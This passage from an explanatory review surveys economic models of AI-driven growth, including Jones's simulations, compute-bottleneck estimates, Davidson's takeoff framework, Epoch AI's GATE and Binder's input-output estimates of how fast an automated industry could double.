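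In their faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a newer version in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

The model has its own measure of feedback, Φ, which works much like the sum in the growth condition: growth explodes if it is above 1. A rough formula for it is

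Φ ≈ (human productivity growth + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth rate

If human productivity grows 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and initial growth is 3 percent, Φ is about 1. An automation rate of about 4 percent, as in the computer industry, raises Φ to roughly 2. Although that is far above the threshold, growth still takes about 40 years to explode, because people remain essential to some tasks for most of that time. A lower σ reduces Φ, which makes an explosion less likely and slower.

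Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few percent of tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. With automation at its historical pace, the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so a long period of ordinary growth would be little evidence of which one the economy is on.

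Jones concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The main disagreement is about how long this will take. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human.

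That goes too far, because σ would matter just as much for a shortage of energy, which the post itself predicts. But the post's point about the data is good, because they end between 2017 and 2023 and contain almost nothing about AI agents. Jones and Tonetti's slow path is a reasonable guide to what happens if AI resembles earlier automation, but it can't show that AI does.

### Researchers and computing power

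The same objection applies to the direct loop. Research on AI software needs people or AI systems to think of changes and computing power to test them. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips, but it doesn't add any chips.

Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that if researchers and experiments are no easier to substitute for each other than this, a software-only acceleration will fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold.

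Suppose researchers and computing power each account for half of research costs. At first, 1 percent more AI researchers speeds up research by 0.5 percent. After a tenfold increase in researchers with the same computing power, another 1 percent adds only 0.27 percent. For progress to keep accelerating at that point, the returns to software research (rS) would have to be above 3.7. With returns near 1, as the usual estimates suggest, progress would never start to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Even an infinite number of AI researchers could speed up research only fivefold, as the table shows.

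The arithmetic is sound, but the 0.7 figure is for workers and machines in factories. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research and couldn't rule out a value of 1 or more.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. They did, and this comparison gives a σ of 2.58, high enough for a software-only acceleration to be possible.

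However, the models these companies were trying to improve also became much larger. A useful experiment may have to be on a similar scale to the newest model, in which case the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. When they allow for this, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

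Both results come from the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The wages are partly guesswork, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The most serious gap is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on the computing power used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either result, but it shows that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the newest models. Running small experiments doesn't remove the problem by itself, because an experiment that always takes a thousandth of the computing power used to train the newest model still needs more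 computing power each time that model grows.

### Scarcity in the indirect loops

If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, the direct loop can run only about as fast as new chips arrive. Its speed then depends on the chip technology, chip production and investment loops. The scarcity also makes each extra chip more valuable, which strengthens these indirect loops. In the example with a σ of 0.7, 1 percent more computing power speeds up research by 0.5 percent before the tenfold increase in AI researchers and by 0.73 percent after it.

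Epoch AI argues that AI could speed up chip supply only if companies used AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably also in the industries that supply that chain. On that view, fast progress in AI software would come after widespread automation.

The indirect loops have scarce inputs of their own. A chip designer who has a thousand new ideas still needs a factory to make test chips. An AI company with plenty of money still needs memory chips and electricity, both of which have been in short supply. Research in other fields involves a lot of physical work. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important.

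These shortages qualify the claim that automating 20 percent of chip research could be enough to start an acceleration. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited AI work on a fifth of the tasks raises research effort to at most 1.56 times its previous level, including the benefit of moving people to the other tasks. If the returns to chip research are 5, chips would eventually be about nine times as good as they would have been otherwise. That gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once, and the loop would need further automation to keep going.

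### When the automated share keeps rising

Davidson and colleagues reply that the ceiling exists only because the calculation holds the automated share of tasks fixed while the number of AI workers grows. AI has been taking over new tasks as it improves, which lets people concentrate on the tasks that are left. If the automated share rises fast enough, the earlier condition for acceleration applies again even when tasks are complements.

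What counts as fast enough follows from the same mathematics. Write h for the share of a sector's tasks that only people can do, N for the number of AI workers, and g for a growth rate. If the number of human workers is constant, human work never becomes the limit as long as

−g(h) ≥ (1−σ) × g(N)

The sector grows as if AI did everything in it, even while people still do some of the work, as long as each 1 percent increase in AI workers comes with a fall of at least 1−σ percent in the share of tasks that need people. With a σ of 0.5, every doubling of the AI workforce has to cut the human share by about 29 percent, for example from 40 percent of tasks to 28 percent.

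Slower automation still counts for something. If the human share falls at half the required pace, the sector contributes to growth as if AI did half its tasks. The earlier condition can therefore keep its form, with f replaced by a measure of pace, p:

p = −g(h) / [(1−σ) × g(N)], up to a maximum of 1

pY + pS·rS + pH·rH + pA·rA/(1−α) > 1

This requirement is demanding when AI grows quickly, and probably much harder to meet than the 13 percent threshold alone. Suppose the AI workforce grows tenfold a year, in line with recent growth in effective compute, and σ is 0.5. For p to reach 13 percent in every sector, the human share of tasks would have to fall by about 14 percent a year. By Jones and Tonetti's count, that is more than three times the rate in the computer industry and about eight times the rate in private business as a whole.

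AI research may be an exception. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a similar condition for it and estimates how fast the human share is shrinking. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the longest tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled every four to seven months.

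In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if two separate returns are both above 1. The return from AI taking over more tasks is about 3.5, and the return from getting more work out of each chip is about 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress accelerates in 49 percent of the simulations. Getting more work out of each chip is the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations, so tasks that only people can do are probably not the bottleneck in AI research in this model. But Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the result does not address Epoch AI's objection.

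### Land and other fixed factors

AI can take over tasks, but it can't make more of some scarce inputs, such as land. When AI does all the work in ordinary production, that sector contributes exactly 1 to the growth condition, because savings can pay for both more machines and more AI workers. If 5 percent of income went to land instead of labour, the contribution would fall to about 0.92, and each round of reinvestment would add less than the last. Fully automating general research contributes another 0.53, so better technology would easily make up the difference.

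With a σ below 1, land is a harder limit. Its share of income rises as everything else becomes abundant, and output eventually reaches a ceiling unless technology makes land more productive. If land starts with 5 percent of income, that ceiling is 3.6 times current output with a σ of 0.3, 20 times with 0.5 and about 1,100 times with 0.7 (bottom row of the table).

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, criticizes people who cite fixed factors as a limit on growth for rarely working out how much growth would be possible before the limit took effect. This criticism is fair. At the usual 2 percent a year, the US economy takes about 150 years to grow twentyfold, so if fixed factors capped output at twenty times today's level, growth could still accelerate greatly before output reached the cap.

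### What would have to be measured

For each sector, researchers need to measure σ and how fast the human share of tasks falls. AI companies could use their own records to answer much of the question about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they split research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Annual figures would replace the assumption that weakens Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. A company could learn more by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their results.

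Researchers need a record of which tasks AI has taken over in chip research and ordinary production, from a better source than ChatGPT's account of history. It must cover the years since 2023 and note which tasks slow the work down once AI has done the rest.

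## Simulations of AI investment and economic growth

The conditions from growth theory show whether a set of loops makes progress accelerate. A simulation produces a path over time by starting from this year's chips, software and output, calculating next year's from them, and repeating. It can include factors that change a loop's speed but not its strength, such as the time needed to build factories. It can also let investment respond to what AI is expected to earn, whereas the growth conditions take the saving rate as given. However, a simulation needs dozens of numbers, and many of them are guesses.

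### Davidson's 2023 framework

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The model therefore tracks how much AI could automate, which may be much more than it has automated.

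The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run, which is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the run. A fixed schedule links effective compute to automation. AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks after a training run equivalent to 10³² operations with 2020 methods, and all of them after a run 10,000 times larger (10³⁶).

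That factor is a guess based on weak evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson thought two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make the factor about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100. He considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

In each time step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run, uses the schedule to find the automated share, and adds AI's work to people's work in software research, chip research and ordinary production. The results determine next year's software, chips and output. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each activity combines labour, capital and effective compute in a function that allows for bottlenecks. Each time total past research spending doubles, chip efficiency doubles about five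 times and software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times.

Davidson's model uses preset growth rates for investment. Once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value. Global spending on computing then doubles about every three years, chip research by people grows 17 percent a year, and the human workforce in software research grows 25 percent a year. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" because nobody in the model decides whether the spending is worthwhile.

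With Davidson's best guesses, rising human investment alone would cross the gap in about 12 years. Letting AI contribute to research and production shortens this to about five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5, while the shorter description of the model gives a median of 3.6 years. World economic growth takes a median of 2.4 years to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year.

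Chips matter about as much as software on this path. Five years before full automation, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.7 years and software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years. Two years before, both double every 1.2 years. These are medians taken separately, so they may not describe any single run, and part of the improvement in chips comes from human researchers. Even so, the results differ greatly from those of simulations in which most of the progress comes from software.

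Davidson's median year for full automation was 2043, which now looks too late. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later simulation by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, comes with a review of earlier models. The review reports that computing power and software both grew faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How GATE works

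Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has an imaginary planner choose investment instead of setting it in advance. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over the whole future, with later consumption discounted by 5 percent a year.

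One turn of the model goes as follows:

1. The planner spends part of world output on chips and research.
2. New chips add to the stock of computing power, while about 30 percent of the old stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better chip designs improve only the chips bought from then on.
3. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of work. AI does 10 percent of tasks at the start and all of them once a training run reaches 10³⁶·⁵ operations. Over the last six factors of ten or so, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points.
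4. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. The hardest task takes a billion times as much computation per worker as the easiest.
5. Human and digital work combine with ordinary capital to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do remain a bottleneck.
6. The planner divides up the larger output, and the cycle starts again.

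The model mostly covers the investment and general growth loops. It does not separately represent AI designing chips or doing software research, because the input to research is money. AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research.

The returns to that money are also fairly low. GATE starts from about the same returns to research effort as Davidson's framework, but assumes that 10 percent more money buys only about 3.5 percent more effective research. Each doubling of spending therefore yields about 1.8 doublings for chips and 0.44 for software.

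### Adjustment costs and the limit on chips

If the planner could turn money into chips at a constant price, it would buy an enormous number at once. GATE prevents this with adjustment costs, which make each chip more expensive the faster the stock grows. If x is the number of new chips in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost of a new chip, as a multiple of its ordinary price, is

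((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

| New chips as a share of the stock | Average cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 |
| 30 percent | 2.3 |
| 50 percent | 3.8 |
| 100 percent | 10 |
| 200 percent | 39 |

The 2 in the formula is a timescale of two years. It is based on a study of 635 chip factories, in which construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that chip supply is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year.

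These costs look too high for growth at the present scale. To match the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing power and replace old chips, the planner would have to add chips at a rate of about 1.5 times the existing stock per year, at about 21 times the ordinary price. AI companies have paid far less than that, probably because existing factory capacity could be switched to AI chips. The formula may be more realistic once further growth depends on new factories.

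GATE also limits how much chips can improve. A dollar's worth of hardware does about 10¹⁸ operations a year at the start and can never do more than 10²³. This limit is based on an estimate of the least energy the present type of transistor could use, and it assumes that electricity costs a tenth of today's price and hardware lasts ten years. The rate of improvement is proportional to the number of factors of ten left before the limit, so it falls to 80 percent of the unlimited rate after a tenfold improvement and to 40 percent after a thousandfold improvement. Chips initially improve by about 28 percent a year, so the limit has little effect in the early years.

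### The default run

With GATE's default settings, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025) call "far too aggressive to be plausible" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. That is roughly 125 times GATE's estimate of what major AI companies were spending in 2024, about $200 billion.

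The planner spends so much because it knows in advance what its investment will return. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and in the model AI will eventually do all their work. Spending half of that amount now may well pay for itself if it brings full automation forward by even a year or so. Real investors don't know that full automation is coming, and no single company would collect the whole gain.

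Potlogea and Ho put more weight on the relation between automation and growth. Growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back for longer.

But these growth rates depend heavily on how quickly automation happens. With a σ of 0.6, unlimited AI work on 30 percent of tasks can raise output to at most about 2.5 times what people would produce without it, even if every displaced worker moves to another task. That gain amounts to growth of about 25 percent a year if it is spread over four years, but less than 5 percent a year over twenty. GATE produces growth closer to the higher figure because the planner's huge investment moves the economy quickly through the early stages of automation, and growth would be much slower if companies took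 longer to automate the same tasks.

### A more cautious run

Epoch AI offers three optional additions to make the model less aggressive. The first represents external benefits, the gains from research that go to people who didn't pay for it. In Potlogea and Ho's cautious run, this leads the planner to treat research as only a tenth as productive as it is. The second makes the planner assign a 50 percent chance to AI never automating more than 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

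With all three in effect, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. The restriction on workers accounts for some of the slowdown. At 40 percent automation, it lowers the ceiling on output from about 3.7 to about 2.2 times the starting level.

In the model, adding the planner's fear to the external benefits cuts initial AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. Nearly all of the cut comes from the fear, because external benefits alone barely change initial investment.

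Cutting spending by more than a third has a surprisingly small effect on AI. At such high levels of investment, the number of new chips rises only with about the fourth root of the money spent, so the planner gets about 11 percent fewer new chips. If research budgets shrink in the same proportion, chips and software improve only about 6 percent more slowly. While automation is rising, an 11 percent reduction in effective compute lowers automation by less than one percentage point.

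The gap widens over the following years, but AI never actually stops at 30 percent of tasks in GATE's equations. Once AI passes that point, the planner invests with full confidence. The addition therefore delays growth but doesn't prevent it. An economy where AI really did stop at 30 percent would look very different, and GATE doesn't simulate that case.

With GATE's starting values, costs rise so steeply that the planner's 125-fold increase in spending buys only about four times as many chips. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that the additions did so little to slow growth. Much of the explanation may be that the last few trillion dollars of investment bought very little.

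### Assumptions that come back as results

*GATE* (2025) assumes its most striking conclusion, that the economy eventually automates everything. In Epoch AI's launch post, the developers acknowledge assuming that any task can be automated given enough computing power and innovation. They also assume that software can replace people in physical work without robots. The date of full automation depends on the 10³⁶·⁵ figure, which comes from an earlier estimate based partly on the human brain and could be wrong by a factor of thousands in either direction.

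Growth levels off after full automation for a similar reason. GATE holds general productivity constant, so it leaves out the general research loop. The paper says this may make its results too conservative. It explains the choice as a practical one, because including this research would often produce hyperbolic growth, which is hard to combine with a planner who looks infinitely far ahead.

Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. The software that searches for the planner's best choices can also get stuck, so Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

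### What reviewers and Epoch AI concluded

Epoch AI published two outside reviews with the model. The economist Ben Golub praised GATE's attention to physical limits and bottlenecks, and thought its separate treatment of software and hardware improvements would become a benchmark for economic models of AI. His main criticism was that σ never changes, whereas AI that does routine tasks for experienced workers today might supervise or replace them later. He thought this could significantly alter the predictions.

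Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment. He questioned whether companies do too little AI research, because companies racing for a monopoly may invest too much and others bear some of the risks they create. If he is right, the addition for external benefits may push investment in the wrong direction.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged that GATE handles reinvestment of AI earnings in chip factories better than earlier models. But he thought it relied on "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. He was unsure how the model treats AI that makes better researchers, or AI that changes how quickly anyone can build a factory. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the path he considered most likely.

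Potlogea and Ho accept part of this. In GATE, software alone can produce a rapid acceleration only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000 percent a year. GATE therefore can't be used to compare the direct loop with the indirect ones, because it almost rules out a fast direct loop from the start.

Potlogea and Ho concluded that AI could speed up growth more easily than they had thought, and that the world may be investing far too little in AI. They call for optimism with moderate confidence and find it hard to see how anyone could rule out explosive growth. The first conclusion is reasonable if it comes with a condition about the speed of automation. The second is much weaker, because the recommended investment from their model is 125 times what investors spend, and the model may be wrong. Potlogea and Ho admit that investors may see flaws in it that they can't.

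### How much later simulations leave to the indirect loops

The AI Futures Project's model, updated in December 2025, is at the opposite extreme. It simulates how AI automates coding inside a leading company, and then research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run. In most runs, software accounts for most of the progress towards AI that can match people. Computing power also grows, but the model's developers set its path as an input. The model does not include chip research by AI, automated chip production or AI's effects on the wider economy.

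Eli Lifland, one of the developers, corrects for this by judgement. With his settings, the model gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, arrives within three years of fully automated coding. He raises this to 60 percent, but raises the chance of arrival within one year only from 26 to 30 percent. He gives the missing hardware and economic loops as one of his two main reasons and says they account for a sizable adjustment to the slower outcomes. In his view, then, these loops matter mainly when software progress doesn't take off by itself. That is a sensible way to treat loops with long lags, but the 17-point increase in the three-year figure is his own estimate, not a simulation result.

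The two approaches sit at either end of a range, with Davidson's framework and the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in between.

| Simulation | What sets investment | AI does chip research | Extra output pays for AI | AI does research outside AI and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | a script | yes | yes | no |
| *GATE* (2025) | a planner | only through larger budgets | yes | no |
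| AI Futures Project (2025) | an outside forecast of computing power | no | no | no |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) | a saving rate | yes | yes | yes |

The 2026 model is the only one that includes every kind of research. In its simulations, a singularity occurs after 6 to 16 years, depending on how much AI automates.

The share of progress attributed to the indirect loops in each simulation therefore depends mostly on which loops its developers included. A fair test would run the same model with and without AI's contribution to chips and output. Davidson's reduction from 12 years to five comes closest, but it also includes the effect of the direct loop.

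None of the four simulations calculates how fast AI and robots could build a chip factory. GATE's two-year timescale stays fixed even after AI has taken over every task in the economy, including construction.

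## Production accounts: how fast automated industry could copy itself

A chip factory consists of concrete, steel, pipes, wiring and very precise machines, all of which come from other factories. Governments keep accounts of what each industry buys from the others, and researchers can use these accounts to estimate how long a fully automated industrial base would take to build a second one of the same size. The estimate indicates how fast the general growth loop could run and, more roughly, how fast the chip production loop could run. But it assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, which was far from true in late 2026.

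### Input-output tables and von Neumann's question

The economist Wassily Leontief developed these accounts, called input-output tables, in the 1930s. Each industry has a column listing what it uses in production. The column for cars, for example, lists how many dollars' worth of steel, electricity and other inputs go into a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. As Damon Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

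The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs and reinvests everything it produces. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy's only good is a machine that makes more machines. Each machine makes 0.8 machines a year, and 10 percent of the stock wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything, the stock grows by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in ln 2/0.7, or about one year. If people consume half the output, the growth rate falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and doubling takes about 2.3 years. Halving investment more than doubles the time because the economy has to replace worn-out machines before it can add any.

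With many industries, the same reasoning gives

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, A contains the inputs each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace each year, and B the buildings and equipment it needs. Everything the economy makes is used as inputs, replaces worn-out equipment, or adds to the stock of buildings and equipment. The solution is the highest growth rate the economy can sustain, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. In the one-good example, A is 0, B is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and D is a tenth of B, so g is again 0.7.

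Real economies grow far more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers to staff extra factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest replaces worn-out capital. If ordinary production were fully automated, the growth condition would give steady exponential growth, at a rate we can calculate with von Neumann's method.

### Binder's estimate

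Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied the method to the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. The 20-month figure seems to assume no construction delays and to count only the output left after replacing worn-out equipment, because halving investment would then lengthen a ten-month doubling time to exactly 20 months.

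He explains the calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts. He first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 robot body works around the clock in place of about four people. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the thinking for about 130 workers. The next steps add costlier mining and energy, delays in delivery and construction, and finally people's consumption. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it, and the times are calculated from his growth rates.

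| What the calculation includes | Doubling time in years, factories used as today | Doubling time in years, factories running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots and computing hardly slow growth, because they are cheap compared with the factories, mines and power stations that the economy also has to copy. If both cost ten times as much, the around-the-clock doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Delays matter more when growth is fast. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished building for two years could otherwise have more than quadrupled.

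Binder gets similar results for other rich countries. In the third part of his series, he estimates that doubling could take only four to eight months if companies redesigned production for cheap robot labour. They could do without offices, put up cheaper buildings that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. The faster end of that range is weakly supported because it depends partly on estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment. Binder says no measurements support those estimates.

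### The slower start

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth this fast. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction about 20 percent instead of 5. In the second part of the series, Binder models the shift to this mix using 71 broader industries. In this model, a planner directs all investment towards growth while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

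Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. If factories run as much as they do today, utilities take 4.3 years to double, but only 1.9 years to double again. Running everything around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, though realistic construction delays raise it to about four years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

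These times start when AI can do all the work and investment has already begun to shift. Like the planner in GATE, Binder's planner makes no mistakes, so the real transition would probably be slower. But cautious investors might not delay it much. In a simpler version of the model, where investors put 13 percent of national output into a separate automated sector, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

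### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), using much rougher methods. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than in their usual work. They expect people to do most of the physical work at first, under AI direction. They expect robot factories that build more robot factories to come next, followed eventually by very small machines that might copy themselves in days or weeks. That last stage is speculative, and its timescale is based mainly on how fast animals such as fruit flies and rats can multiply.

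In the first stage, AI watches workers through cameras and sensors, advises them as they work and reorganizes whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this makes workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Former office workers double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains increase physical output about tenfold.

Tenfold seems much too high. The best firms do better partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two factors overlap. Doubling the workforce wouldn't double output unless the new workers also had machines to use. Without extra machines, output would rise by about half if labour's share of income is 0.6, as in the growth models. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* also pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, and doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly.

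Binder's third part more usefully compares factories near the top of their industry with the average factory. The top factories produce roughly 50 percent more per unit of input, but only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management. This implies that running factories better would raise output per unit of input by 10 to 20 percent, rather than by a factor of three.

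Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robot factories could copy themselves. In the first, they compare US manufacturers' 2022 output, about $2.6 trillion after subtracting inputs, with the $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment used to produce it. (The note prints both figures as billions.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce its own value in capital. They think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, reducing the time to a year or less.

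The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them unusually quickly, raises the estimate to one or two years. If AI did the cognitive work for free, a robot might cost half as much, which would bring the estimate back to about one year.

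The payback method is a poor guide to how fast an economy can double. Binder's cheaper robots pay for themselves in six weeks, yet his economy takes about a year to double because the rest of it is harder to copy than the robots. Davidson and Hadshar also give the method less weight. In their main text, they estimate that the first robot doublings would take around a year each, but at the end of their appendix they give "a few years". The longer estimate fits better with recent experience, since the world's stock of robots took six years to double last time, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

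Their note also covers acceleration, which Binder leaves out by holding technology fixed. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before robots become cheap enough for the growth rate itself to double. If this takes three doublings each time, and the first three take a year each, nine doublings take a little over five years instead of nine. The evidence for this range is mixed. The values for the whole economy (3) and for Moore's law (0.2) come from Bloom and colleagues, and match the inverses of the returns to research in the growth condition. These values therefore seem to measure doublings of research effort instead of production, and to apply to robots only if research grows along with output.

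### Scarce tasks, machine tools, resources and regulation

Both estimates assume full automation, but Binder argues that a few missing tasks would matter less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could help with it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At the speeds in his model, that would take six to ten years, by which time AI might have learned the last task. The argument is much weaker if only a few specialists can do the missing task, such as repairing the machines that print chips. It also depends on the missing share being small, because if people had to do a quarter of the tasks, labour would run short once output had grown fourfold.

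How fast an industrial base can copy itself depends mainly on whether AI can do the tasks in construction, metalworking and machine building. Whether it can replace doctors or childminders has little effect.

Machine tools, which cut and shape the parts of other machines, would be scarce at first, but the shortage should pass fairly quickly. According to the fourth part of Binder's series, the industry could in about four weeks produce enough to replace all the machine tools that it and its suppliers use.

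Energy is a more lasting limit. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, and poorer metal ores would barely reduce growth, but building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time for industry running around the clock rises from 0.9 years to about 1.5, before counting delays or consumption. Readers objected that four hours of storage is too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

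His summary figures, the basis of the table above, use a smaller energy penalty that raises the doubling time only to 1.0 years. Two years is therefore a fairer estimate than one for an economy that avoids fossil fuels, even if it reinvests everything. The fourth part describes a lightweight solar system that could produce, in about ten days, the energy needed to copy itself, but it requires technology that nobody has deployed at scale.

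Permits and planning rules would slow growth but might not stop it. Even if buildings sat unfinished for two years on average, the doubling time before consumption would be only about 18 months. Binder thinks outright bans would fail because the work would move to another state or country, which would become much richer. That may be true of robots and steel, but it is less convincing for advanced chips because a handful of companies in a few countries control the essential steps, and their governments could block expansion if they agreed to.

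One forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the accounts make it hard to argue that factories physically can't multiply this fast, but they contain no information about when machines will be able to run the factories.

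### What robots could do in 2026

Binder thinks AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the machines are good enough and mainly lack a competent controller.

The best factory result of 2026 was for one narrow job. In November, Google DeepMind announced a pilot test in which its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model controlled a humanoid robot on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robot moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate. That is impressive for loose parts on a real line, but a robot that fails one time in 25 would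 still need people nearby. In the same project, a general-purpose Gemini model generated thousands of practice simulations and helped find out why tasks failed, so AI was already speeding up the development of robots.

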